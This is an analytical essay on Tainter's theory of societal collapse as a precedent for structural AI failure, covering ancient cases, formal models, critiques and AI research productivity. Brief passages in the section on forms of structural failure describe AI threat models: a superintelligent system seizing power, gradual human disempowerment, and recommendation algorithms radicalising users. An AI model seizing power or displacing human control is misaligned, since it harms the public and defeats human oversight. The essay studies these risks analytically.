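# The collapse of complex societies as a precedent for structural AI failure

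## What collapse means and why it is compared with AI risk

Societal collapse is the rapid breakdown of the institutions that hold a large society together. It has happened many times, including to the cities of the Indus Valley around 1750 BC, the Western Roman Empire in the fifth century AD, and the Maya of the southern lowlands around AD 900. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see these collapses as a precedent for what could happen to a civilization that relies on AI for its administration, trade and infrastructure. They worry that its connected parts could fail together or decay over time, even if no hostile machine or malicious person caused it. How well the past supports this worry depends on what broke down in each case, and people use "collapse" to mean several different things.

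### Complexity and collapse

Much of the literature follows the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who defined collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Tainter's idea of complexity covers a society's size, the number and variety of its parts, its range of specialised roles, and the organisation that makes these work together. A hunter-gatherer society contains a few dozen distinct roles at most, while modern European censuses list between 10,000 and 20,000 occupations.

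In Tainter's definition, "established" means that the society had held its level of complexity, or been building towards it, for more than one or two generations, which rules out the short-lived Carolingian Empire. "Rapid" means a few decades at most. Tainter calls a smaller or slower loss weakness or decline. However, his own examples don't fit the time limit well. About 150 years separate the first destruction of the Mycenaean palaces in Greece from the end of that civilization, and 81 years separate the final division of the Roman Empire from the removal of the last western emperor. A few decades fits the fall of a single palace or province better than the fall of a whole civilization. This loose time limit matters for AI because the scenarios range from an outage lasting hours to an erosion over generations.

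A loss of complexity also differs from the end of a government, economic decline and mass death, although the four often occur together. A state can lose its government or its empire without a lasting loss of complexity. In Istanbul in 1918, about three weeks after the Turkish authorities stopped doing their jobs, Allied troops found no trains, unsafe water, corpses at street corners and police who lived on blackmail, but a new Turkish state was in place within five years. Britain, France and Spain each lost an empire and kept their administration at home.

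Collapse and economic decline can each happen without the other. When the Western Chou dynasty fell in 771 BC, China broke up into contending regional states and did not reunite until 221 BC. Tainter counts this as a collapse because China lost its political unity. Yet during those centuries Confucius taught, the rival schools of classical Chinese philosophy emerged, and technology and the economy developed considerably. In the Great Depression of the 1930s, output fell steeply in countries whose courts, ministries and professions kept working.

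Tainter describes a marked and rapid drop in population as typical of collapse, but leaves open whether it is a cause or a consequence. For Mycenaean Greece, he reports estimates of a 75 to 90 percent loss. Even a loss that large leaves survivors, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) accordingly distinguishes civilizational collapse from extinction, since a society may lose its political organisation, industry and advanced technology while large populations live on. The paper also distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether it is reversible, since a very long one may still end in recovery.

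*What is societal collapse and why does it matter*, a paper from the University of British Columbia, objects that Tainter's definition, in terms of lost hierarchy, does not explain why collapse is bad. Most people, for example, would celebrate the fall of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century. The paper proposes defining collapse instead as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet its population's basic needs. This definition better explains why collapse matters, but Tainter's is easier to apply to ruins and records, because an archaeologist can observe a loss of complexity without first settling who was worse off for it.

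### Two ancient cases

The Late Bronze Age collapse began in the eastern Mediterranean in about 1200 BC. The Hittite Empire, which had ruled most of Anatolia along with Syria and Cyprus, disappeared, and the central Anatolian plateau had no towns for a century or more. On the Greek mainland, the Mycenaean kingdoms lost their palaces, specialist craftsmen and writing. According to the counts available to Tainter in 1988, the number of occupied settlements there fell from 320 in the thirteenth century to 130 in the twelfth and 40 in the eleventh. The collapse therefore affected many people besides kings and scribes, although a few districts gained people while others emptied.

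The Roman Empire split permanently into western and eastern halves in AD 395. The western half included Italy, Gaul, Spain, Britain and the western part of North Africa. It then lost province after province, and in 476 the general Odoacer deposed its last emperor. The effect on ordinary people depended on where they lived. According to a 1937 account that Tainter quotes, Britain had lost public order, its villas and most of its towns by about 500. Egypt and Syria belonged to the eastern half, which had its capital at Constantinople and lasted almost a thousand years longer than the western half.

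### Risk without a culprit

Neither case has an obvious counterpart in the usual early classification of AI risks, which divided them into misuse, where someone uses AI for a harmful purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, the bad actor or the faulty machine. They proposed a "structural perspective" to cover the remaining risks, which arise from incentives and from the way systems interact. They used the example of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

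They also propose a test, which is whether the danger would have dropped sharply if one person or organisation had behaved differently. If so, misuse or accident describes it well enough. If the danger would have stayed about the same, the problem is structural. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914, whose trains ran as their designers intended. On one well-known but still disputed interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to bring on a war that many of those governments saw as defensive.

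Competition can also affect how the technology is designed. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its rivals. At the time, the company's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

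Somebody at Uber made a bad decision, but the case is still structural because other engineers under the same pressure might well have made the same one. Blame is therefore a poor guide to whether a failure is structural. In a discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested instead that "structural" implies that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

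In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) later sorted structural risks by where the chain of causes begins. Some begin in society, as when a commercial or geopolitical race pushes a developer to release a model before testing it properly. Others begin with the AI system, such as social media recommendation algorithms, which many suspect of nudging users towards more extreme material. The rest are harmful feedback loops, as when distrust over autonomous weapons raises tension between states, and the tension speeds up the arms race that caused the distrust. Kilian concedes that it can be hard to tell which cause came first. He also notes that some researchers think most AI risks are fundamentally structural. If they are right, the label would be nearly useless for picking out a particular danger, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test gives it a narrower meaning.

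*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the 2008 financial crisis as an example of a structural failure in which every part was in order. Many institutions made choices that were reasonable individually but together threatened the whole financial system, so no single bank's decision caused the crisis. On this view, AI systems could together cause a similar failure even if each one worked as designed.

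### The argument from precedent

Writers who compare AI with ancient collapse tend to leave the argument in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Complex societies have broken down without a single culprit.
2. Interdependence between their parts, and the decay of their institutions, did much of the work.
3. Dependence on AI increases both interdependence and institutional decay.
4. A society that depends on AI could therefore break down by the same route.

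The claim about culprits is the easiest to accept, as long as it is kept separate from claims about causes, because a collapse can have a single cause and still have no culprit. Historians have never agreed on how many causes Rome's fall had. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) recounts that Edward Gibbon attributed it mainly to the decline of traditional values, while J. B. Bury in 1923 saw several unconnected misfortunes that happened to coincide. The same paper classes Tainter's theory, in which added complexity brings smaller and smaller benefits, as a single-cause account, although nobody plots that decline in benefits.

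Invasion is the obvious counterexample to the view that societies collapse from internal causes, since Rome had enemies. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, replies that societies usually survive many invasions, bad harvests and internal conflicts before the one that supposedly destroys them, so blaming the last shock is cherry-picking, and an explanation must show why the society had become fragile. This is a good reason to look for internal causes, but a weaker reason to rule out invasion, because a later attack may have been larger than the earlier ones or have come at the same time as a plague.

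The claim that interdependence and institutional decay were major causes of collapse is harder to establish. Tainter finds a common pattern before collapse: provinces revolt or break away, revenue falls, the army weakens, and the population grows more disaffected as its rulers demand more. This pattern shows that decay occurred but not that it caused the collapse, and nobody can rerun the fifth century without decay to find out. Support for the claim therefore has to come from the details of the two cases.

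*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, describes AI systems as "hyper-connectors" that link previously separate domains, so that a technical fault or an attack in one can spread to another. The study adds that optimisation by AI may reduce resilience by locking societies into rigid infrastructure. These are pathways that experts consider possible, not measurements of how much AI has increased interdependence. The case about institutions rests more on reasoning. Kilian expects businesses and governments to hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible gain in efficiency, and to give up a little control with every step. The premise does not address whether AI might also make institutions cheaper to run and easier to repair.

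Even if all of this holds, it shows only that a breakdown could happen, not how likely one is or that it would lead to extinction. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh raises the objection to her own position that civilizations have collapsed before, and nobody equates those collapses with human extinction or an unrecoverable loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* argues that evidence of a long disruption is not enough, and that anyone who claims a collapse would be permanent has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

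One of Tainter's observations may help supply such an explanation. He notes that complex societies often consist of smaller units, such as villages or former states, that could once stand alone, and that after a collapse people fall back on those units as far as the units can still support themselves. A society whose towns and firms had lost that ability would have much less to fall back on.

### Who has drawn the comparison

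The explicit comparison with ancient collapse comes mostly from essayists. The most direct example is *How AI Is A Sign Of Collapse*, which quotes Tainter at length and treats AI as a case of his theory because it takes enormous expense and energy for marginal gains. The essay presents AI as a symptom of an industrial civilization that is already getting poor returns and spending still more on them, so AI need not cause the collapse. It also relies on a Goldman Sachs analyst's opinion, given eighteen months after generative AI appeared, that nobody had found a transformative use for it. AI's progress since then has made that opinion outdated.

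Matthew Butterick's essay *The collapse of complex societies*, which takes its title from Tainter's book, makes the comparison more loosely. Butterick sets the book beside *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 computer study of population, industry and resources, and asks whether AI presents new risks or only one that earlier writers had already predicted. He does not work out how AI would cause harm.

Other versions of the comparison attribute collapse to a loss of social cohesion. Roman traces this idea to Ibn Khaldun, who argued in 1377 that civilizations rise and fall with group solidarity, which is strong among a society's founders and fades as its leaders grow remote from everyone else. If recommendation algorithms set people against one another, AI would contribute directly to collapse under this theory, but not under a theory based on costs. The weakness of such explanations, as Roman observes,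 is that they rely on something vague that nobody can measure.

Researchers on structural risk have been more cautious about antiquity. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want historians to join the field, but their own precedent is the railway timetable. Kasirzadeh treats the history of collapse as a difficulty to answer. In *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the 'Great Simplification'* (Resilience, 2026), a policy consultant writing under the pen name Paul Arbair reports that Tainter, too, still seemed unwilling to relate his theory to the present in interviews in August 2025 and February 2026. Tainter was less reserved in his book, where he wrote, in a passage that Butterick quotes, that the next collapse, if it comes, will be global, because no nation can collapse alone any longer. If he was right, a modern collapse would differ in an important way from ancient ones such as Rome's, in which the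 eastern half of the empire outlasted the western.

### Three forms of structural failure

"Structural AI failure" can mean at least three things, and the ancient cases are more relevant to some than to others. The simplest is a loss of AI services, in which the systems that hospitals, banks or ministries rely on stop working or become unusable, and staff find they cannot do the work without them. This could happen in an afternoon, but it would be a collapse in Tainter's sense only if the failure spread and the organisations did not recover.

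Kasirzadeh describes a slower, accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived brings it down. She contrasts this with a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system seizes power. Of the three prospects, accumulative risk looks most like an ancient collapse, or at least like Roman's account of one, in which the society's fragility needs more explanation than the final shock.

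Jan Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment in 2025 as the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. This could happen without any collapse that an archaeologist could find, even while trade grew and ministries multiplied. Tainter's definition of collapse fits this case poorly because it counts the roles that people fill together with the organisation that connects them. The two shrank together in the societies he studied, but if AI took over most of the roles, people could become less specialised while the organisation became more elaborate.

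## Tainter's theory of diminishing returns to complexity

A society has to feed its clerks, soldiers and judges, who grow no food of their own. Tainter's explanation of collapse concerns what a society gets back for that expense as it becomes more complex. It has four propositions:

1. Human societies are organisations for solving problems.
2. Their institutions need energy to keep going.
3. Greater complexity costs more per head.
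4. As a way of solving problems, investment in complexity often reaches a point after which its marginal return falls.

"Energy" here covers food, fuel, labour and money, and before fossil fuels most of it was human labour. The theory depends mainly on the fourth proposition, which concerns marginal returns. A marginal return is the extra benefit from one more unit of investment, and it can fall while the total benefit is still growing. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, cites a 1924 Soviet study in which each year of schooling raised a worker's skills, but the gain fell from an average of 14.5 percent a year in the first two years to 8 percent in the third and 4 to 5 percent a year in the next three.

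Tainter expects whole societies to follow the same pattern, because people try the cheapest and most widely useful solutions first. Later solutions cost more and create further costs. A state that digs irrigation canals needs officials to run them, food for the officials, and perhaps soldiers to guard the new fields. Much of this spending only restores what people had before. If the food supply drops below about 2,000 calories per person per day, canals and officials may bring it back to that level, but at a higher cost than before.

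Tainter draws this as a curve, with complexity on the horizontal axis and its benefits on the vertical axis. At first the curve steepens, since each increase in complexity brings more benefit than the one before. Past a point labelled C1, benefits keep rising but by less each time, and he expects inflation, higher taxes and ideological quarrels. Past C2 the total benefit falls, because taxation has become heavy enough to reduce what people produce. At C3 the society gets no more from its institutions than it did at C1, but uses far more resources to maintain them.

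### Why falling returns make a society vulnerable

A reserve is spare output or stored surplus that a society can use to deal with an unexpected shock. Every large society has trouble somewhere, such as a local crop failure or a border raid, and keeps standing arrangements for dealing with it. Larger shocks are rarer, and only a reserve can cover them. Tainter argues that as returns fall, rulers spend the reserve on running costs. The society then has to meet the next large shock from its ordinary budget, and if it survives, it is weaker when another arrives. In *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience*, Tainter (2014) still makes spare capacity for solving problems a condition of resilience.

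A simple equation can illustrate Tainter's argument, though he gives none for his curve. Let C be the society's complexity, measured by the resources needed to maintain it each year, and let the yearly benefit be 20√C. Quadrupling C then only doubles the benefit.

| Complexity and its cost (C) | Benefit (20√C) | Surplus in a normal year | Surplus after a 30% loss of output | Largest loss it can cover |
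|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 75 | 45 | 75% |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 50% |
| 225 | 300 | 75 | −15 | 25% |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | −120 | 0% |

The society has the same surplus in a normal year, 75, at C = 25 and at C = 225, but it is more vulnerable to a fall in output at the higher level. If a drought cuts output by 30 percent, the simpler society produces 70 instead of 100 and has 45 left after using 25 to maintain its complexity. The more complex society produces 210 instead of 300, which is 15 less than the 225 it needs.

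The difference depends entirely on the assumption that costs stay fixed during the shock. If both societies could also cut their costs by 30 percent, each would keep a surplus of 52.5. Real costs are probably somewhere between fixed and fully adjustable. A king can put off building a temple during a famine, but he still has to pay the garrison, and he may need a bigger one.

The example also exposes a gap in Tainter's account. He dates the growing danger from the point where the marginal return starts to fall. In the example it falls from the very beginning, yet the surplus goes on growing until C = 100, where one more unit of complexity brings in exactly one more unit of benefit. Up to then the society could store more grain every year. The share of output that it can afford to lose does shrink from the beginning, as the last column shows. So falling marginal returns make a society more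 sensitive to a proportional loss straight away, but they eat into its reserves only once extra complexity costs more than it brings in. (The equation is also kinder than Tainter's curve, because 20√C never turns down.)

Tainter's other reason is that villages, merchants and provincial nobles have less and less cause to stay in a society as taxes rise while roads, canals and frontier defences decay. If the figures in the table are read as amounts per head, a province inside a society at C = 225 has a surplus of 75, the same as it could have alone at C = 25. If complexity rises any further, its people would be better off outside, provided they can run their own affairs at C = 25. Some provinces try to break away, and peasants sometimes rebel. Peasants may also stop caring whether the state survives, which Tainter regards as another common response. Rulers then spend more on winning people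 over or forcing them to obey, which raises costs again.

In the book's last chapter, reprinted in *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter concludes that collapse can make economic sense, since many people may be better off without institutions that take more than they give, though not those who cannot produce their own food. He adds that collapse happens only in a power vacuum. If a province leaves one state and has a strong neighbour, the neighbour absorbs it and the region stays as complex as it was. He suggests that this is why European states since the fall of Rome have kept up expensive armies and administrations whatever the return, and why their peasants fought for a share in government when leaving would have gained them nothing.

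### Why a society does not stop at its best point

If added complexity stops being worthwhile at C = 100, a prudent society would stay there. Tainter argues that societies keep adding complexity because new problems keep arising. Hunter-gatherers can scatter when food runs short, but a dense farming population has nowhere to go and must solve the problem through more organisation. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an anonymous reader's essay on Tainter's book, considers this answer weak, calls it the book's greatest flaw, and asks why Rome did not give up territories that cost more than they yielded.

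The essay then pieces together a better answer from remarks scattered through the book. It separates complexity that a society can reverse from complexity that it can't. A government can close a laboratory or give up a province. It has much more trouble simplifying its tax code, because taxpayers find loopholes, officials close them, and each round adds specialists on both sides. Public benefits are also hard to withdraw, because people soon regard free bread as the least they are owed, and the ruler has to go on paying for it just to keep the peace. If this is right, the theory applies best to government and much less well to activities such as farming, where people can abandon the worst land.

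Tainter later described a large exception. In the seventh century the Byzantine Empire, the eastern half of the Roman Empire, lost its richest provinces to Arab armies and could not raise more tax from what remained. Around 659 it cut military pay in half, for the second time that century, and gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service. It merged provincial civil administration into the army. Cities in Anatolia shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. The empire recovered, and after 840 it nearly doubled in size. Tainter calls such deliberate simplification truly rare, but he adds it to the possible outcomes for a society, where his 1988 book had concentrated on collapse. He now describes three: a society can collapse, it can simplify and recover, or it can keep growing more complex with the help of new resources.

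Alexander and Tainter disagree about how far societies can choose to simplify. Alexander (2012), in *Resilience through simplification*, accepts most of Tainter's framework but argues that past a certain point complexity becomes the problem, and that the right response is to use fewer resources. Tainter (2011), in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, argues that conservation is not enough, because societies usually become more complex to solve problems and must then find more resources. The Byzantine case only partly supports Alexander, because the emperors simplified after losing their tax base, when they had few other options.

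### Energy subsidies and inventions

An energy subsidy is a new source of energy or wealth that supports more complexity. In antiquity it usually came from conquest, and in modern times it has come from fossil fuel. If a subsidy raises the benefit in the worked example from 20√C to 30√C, the society at C = 225 takes in 450 a year. Its surplus rises from 75 to 225 without any reduction in complexity, and a 30 percent loss of output would still leave a surplus of 90. The surplus is now largest at C = 225 instead of C = 100.

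The relief may not last. If the society grows to about C = 506, a loss of more than a quarter of its output will again put it in deficit. If the subsidy then ends, the society will be 56 short even in a good year. Tainter expects conquest to follow this pattern because it yields the most at the start, when the victor seizes stored wealth. Afterwards the victor must garrison and govern the new land, defend a longer border, and deal with subjects who gradually win rights and become harder to exploit.

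An invention can shift the curve in the same way, and sometimes it helps make the next one possible. Tainter's example is the steam engine, which pumped water out of coal mines. That made coal cheaper, which made it worthwhile to build more engines. He still expects the curve to bend downwards again each time, partly because research gets harder. *Nexus of Population, Energy, Innovation, and Complexity* (Tainter, 2016) extends the claim to innovation and fossil energy together. But the theory doesn't specify how long a subsidy will last or how soon another will appear, and Tainter attributes Europe's success since the Renaissance partly to luck in finding new resources.

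### Two formal versions

Ugo Bardi, Sara Falsini and Ilaria Perissi turned Tainter's theory into a stock-and-flow model in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*. The model tracks four quantities, called stocks, and the flows between them. The stocks are natural resources, the economy, the bureaucracy (which includes the army, court and priests) and pollution. The economy draws on resources, the bureaucracy draws on the economy, and everything ends up as pollution. Each flow is proportional to the sizes of the stocks it connects, so a larger economy uses up resources faster. The bureaucracy also raises production slightly, multiplying it by one plus the bureaucracy's size. In the main run, resources start at 1, the economy at 0.1 and the bureaucracy at 0.01, and nothing refills the resources.

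In the simulation, the economy grows first and the bureaucracy follows, then both shrink, usually faster than they grew. Plotted against the size of the bureaucracy, production rises, peaks and falls, but it does not retrace its path on the way down. Halving the bureaucracy does not restore the production seen at that size during the growth phase, because the society has since used up much of its resources. Under other settings the bureaucracy disappears before the economy does, or outlives it, and the researchers compare these outcomes to feudal Europe and to Constantinople.

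Bardi and colleagues count this as support for Tainter, but the decline follows from their assumption that the resources are non-renewable. They acknowledge that the society's end is then unavoidable unless it finds new resources. They also ran a simpler version with only resources and an economy, and its curve looks, if anything, more like Tainter's than the full model's does. Depletion can therefore produce the shape without a separate bureaucracy. This is awkward for their claim of support, because Tainter rejects depletion as a sufficient explanation, arguing that complex societies are good at coping with shortages. Bardi and colleagues found a similar shape in American whaling between 1820 and 1880 when they plotted sperm oil production against fleet tonnage, and they blame overhunting for that industry's collapse.

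The second model, from *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2021), leaves out depletion. It simulates 400 randomly linked nodes, each standing for something like a family line. All begin as labourers and produce one unit each in a perfect year. An administrator produces nothing, but any labourer linked to one counts as coordinated, and n coordinated labourers together produce n^1.05 units in the example run. By that formula, 380 coordinated labourers produce about 511 units instead of 380.

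At each step the program draws a number between 0 and 1 for the resources available that year, usually close to 1 and occasionally much lower. If output per node then falls below a set requirement, the coordinated labourer with the most links permanently becomes an administrator. The first administrator is the labourer with the most links. Early appointments raise output because they bring many labourers into coordination. Later appointments add little coordination because hardly any labourers are left to coordinate, and each one removes a worker. Once 100 of the 400 nodes are administrators, the other 300 produce at most about 399 units in a perfect year, roughly what 400 labourers produced with no administrators. Shortfalls then become more frequent and lead to more appointments, until every node is an administrator and output is zero.

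Schunck and colleagues found that making coordination more productive could delay or prevent this, as could letting nodes change roles at random. Random changes usually kept the society going for a very long time if on average at least one of the 400 nodes changed role at each step. Much lower rates could make things worse, because at first they only helped administration to spread. Survival here means only that production never reached zero. In one run where about eight nodes changed role at each step, the society settled with slightly more than half its members in administration and output at about half of the requirement.

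In this model too, the assumptions largely determine the outcome. Shocks always add administrators, and only the random swaps remove them. The researchers acknowledge this and defend it by citing Tainter's view that societies rarely simplify by choice. The simulation shows that his argument is coherent, since a society that followed these rules would ruin itself, but it gives no reason to think that Rome or the Maya followed them.

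Reproducing a collapse in a model is poor evidence about its cause, because different causes can produce similar curves. In one model the society runs out of resources and in the other it runs out of workers, yet both produce a curve like Tainter's. A proper test would be to measure the model's constants in a real society, without adjusting them to fit the collapse, and then use them to predict something that a rival model gets wrong, such as whether output fell before or after the administration stopped growing. Neither paper does this, and both describe their models as illustrations.

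### Objections

A major reason for the lack of such a test is that complexity is hard to measure and has no accepted unit. Existential Crunch, a blog that reviews research on collapse, raises the question of how it could be measured at all, and Schunck and colleagues concede that evidence of how it changes over time is scarce. Bardi and colleagues use the size of the Roman army as a proxy in one graph and the tonnage of whaling ships in another. Benefits are just as hard to measure. To show that American health care was becoming less productive, Tainter divided life expectancy by health spending as a share of national income, and found a drop of nearly 60 percent between 1930 and 1982. But that ratio falls whenever that share grows faster than life expectancy, and it omits benefits such as a mended hip or a painless birth. It also measures average returns, while the theory concerns marginal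 returns.

A defender can reply that the theory works sector by sector, where measurement is easier. American dairy farmers, for instance, raised the yield per cow by 50 percent between 1850 and 1910, while output per unit of labour fell by 17.5 percent. The reply is fair, but falling returns in one sector don't show that returns fall for a society as a whole, because people can move to sectors with better returns, as many farm workers did.

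The theory is also hard to refute. Tainter writes that once returns are falling, collapse becomes a matter of mathematical probability, because a shock the society cannot survive will eventually come. He says in the later chapter that if the Germanic tribes had not brought Rome down, Arabs, Mongols or Turks would have. A society that survives despite falling returns therefore doesn't disprove the theory, because it may still collapse later. Even if its marginal returns never fall, a society with a constant 1 percent chance of a fatal shock each year has only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five centuries.

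The theory requires that yearly risk to rise as returns fall. In principle, researchers could test this by checking whether shocks of similar size cause societies to collapse more often late on the curve than early. Tainter makes two such comparisons, both from Rome. Rome survived its defeats by Hannibal, but a proportionally smaller loss at Hadrianople in 378 weakened it badly. The disastrous invasions of the early fifth century were also smaller than those it had beaten back in the late third. But he says that a full quantitative test is impossible for lack of records, and the three cases he examines in detail in the 1988 book (the Western Roman Empire, the Maya and the Chacoans of the American Southwest) all collapsed. Without survivors for comparison, these cases cannot show that falling returns distinguish societies that collapsed from those that lasted. His later addition of Byzantium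 and modern Europe helps, but it also lets him explain either outcome.

The Soviet Union shows how open to interpretation this is. It broke up three years after Tainter's book ruled out the collapse of any single nation, and Astral Codex Ten counts this as a failed prediction. One could answer that the successor states kept their ministries, schools and factories, so the country lost its unity but not its complexity. Yet by that standard, Western Chou China, which Tainter counts as a collapse, would not be one.

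Other critics doubt that complexity makes a society fragile. Bardi (2015), in *The Fall of the Mediterranean society during the Bronze age*, points out that IBM has outlived many small technology firms, and argues that large organisations are often more resilient because they can support more stabilising mechanisms. In a simulation of pre-modern societies by Guzmán and colleagues (2018), which Schunck and colleagues discuss, collapses faded once societies became complex and could farm intensively on a large scale. Schunck and colleagues attribute this result to the simulation's design, in which a society is either complex or not, so it can't keep adding layers, and the food supply limits the size of its warrior class.

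The IBM comparison is weaker than it looks, because it sets one famous survivor against all the start-ups that failed. But the general point is sound, and Tainter can accept most of it. In his later work he says that complexity works most of the time, and he does not claim that complex societies are inherently fragile. Granaries, reserve troops and spare officials all make a society safer, but they have to be paid for every year, and he claims that each extra unit of spending eventually buys less protection. Finding out whether a particular society has reached that stage takes evidence beyond its size.

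The most damaging objection may be that Tainter treats a society as a single problem-solver and pays too little attention to elites who profit from complexity. He partly anticipates this, arguing that his theory holds whether the state arose to meet general needs or to protect a ruling class, because even an exploitative ruler has to pay for loyalty or force. He also argues that greed and misrule are too common in complex societies to explain, by themselves, something as unusual as collapse. But the amount an elite takes can vary, just as marginal returns can, so it could still help explain why a particular society collapsed.

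How far a society adds complexity depends a good deal on who receives the benefits. If an elite in the worked example takes a fifth of the benefits and pays a tenth of the costs, its surplus peaks at C = 400, where it gains 40 a year. At that point the society as a whole has no surplus, and everyone else is 40 in deficit. Such an elite would have good reason to keep adding offices long after C = 100, the best point for the society. This is a simpler explanation of why a society grows past that point than an endless supply of new problems. Tainter came close to it in 2006, when he wrote that benefits often go to the top of a hierarchy while those at the bottom pay, so that cost cannot restrain growth until the institution no longer works.

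Some rival theories focus on elites. Existential Crunch summarises the work of Peter Turchin, who uses large historical datasets to argue that population growth lowers wages and produces more would-be leaders than there are positions, and that their rivalry eventually ends in something like a civil war. If Turchin is right, a cheaper administration would not remove the danger and might worsen the rivalry by cutting the number of posts.

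## Whether AI raises or lowers the returns to complexity

An invention can postpone the decline that Tainter predicts if it lets a society get more benefit from the same organisation, as the steam engine did. AI might do this for problem-solving in general, because it can take over part of the work of researchers, engineers and clerks. But it also needs data centres, power stations and people to check what it produces. Research is a good field in which to compare these benefits and demands, because economists were measuring its returns long before AI could do any of it.

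### Research before AI

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. By the time they wrote, a doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) repeats the figure that research productivity across the whole economy halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep growth steady. The blog Nintil mentions a later study that found much the same outside the United States.

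Returns to chip research have fallen if progress means percentage growth, but risen enormously if it means added density. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that after some 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling therefore adds about 32 million times as much density as the first one did. Even with 18 times as many people working on it, each of them adds nearly 1.8 million times as much as a researcher did then. Tainter's theory depends instead on how much better off a doubling leaves people, which is much harder to measure.

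In *Productivity of Invention*, Lobo, Tainter and Strumsky looked for falling returns in US patent records and concluded that the usual optimism that innovation will stay as productive as it has been may be unwarranted. Their measure, patents per inventor, depends on team size. If the typical patent goes from two inventors to three and nothing else changes, the ratio drops by a third. Such a drop could mean that inventions now need more specialists, as Tainter expects, or that firms now name more of the contributors as inventors.

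A newer study suggests the opposite. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), describes 45 years of data on patenting by American firms. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and the elasticity, meaning the percentage increase in patents that comes with a 1 percent increase in research, was flat or rising. The marginal return is the average return multiplied by the elasticity, so in this data the marginal return to research, measured in patents, was rising. But if a society employs more and more researchers and its economy grows no faster, it is getting less growth per researcher, however many patents they file.

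One explanation for falling returns is the "burden of knowledge," the idea that as discoveries accumulate, newcomers have to study longer before they can add anything. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* reports some evidence for it. If this is the main obstacle, AI might remove much of it, because developers can copy a trained model, whereas every human researcher has to learn the field from the beginning.

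### AI as a cheaper way to solve problems

Conquest and coal brought in wealth or energy from outside. AI uses energy, so it is a subsidy only in the looser sense that it may save many times the cost of its electricity by making problems cheaper to solve. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) offers some of the most direct evidence that it can. The study gave eight open-ended problems in AI research to 20 models and 24 human experts. Each model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor and was measured against the best human attempt at the same problem.

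Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient with processor time as the best experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, counting processor time, the coding agent and the expert's salary. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final answers has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up.

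Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component missing from the existing literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this doesn't distinguish the models from the people. It may only mean that the problems rewarded skilful recombination of existing ideas.

One of their smaller experiments looks a lot like Tainter's curve. When they made an older model, Opus 5.0, think at length between experiments, it became about 1.38 times as efficient with processor time, though the result is uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. Each run also cost 53 percent more. With the longer thinking, Opus 5.0 did about as well as Opus 5.5 but cost 42 percent more. Returns fell as they spent more on one model, and the next model reached about the same result for less, much as Tainter describes inventions pushing the curve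 outwards for a while.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on whether better models help their users more. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

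AI has also solved problems that people had been unable to solve. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and dates from 1859. If people solve the easiest problems first, it should have been one of the hardest left. The proof is strong evidence of what AI can do but weaker evidence about returns, because measuring returns also requires knowing the cost, including the cost of attempts on problems that AI failed to solve.

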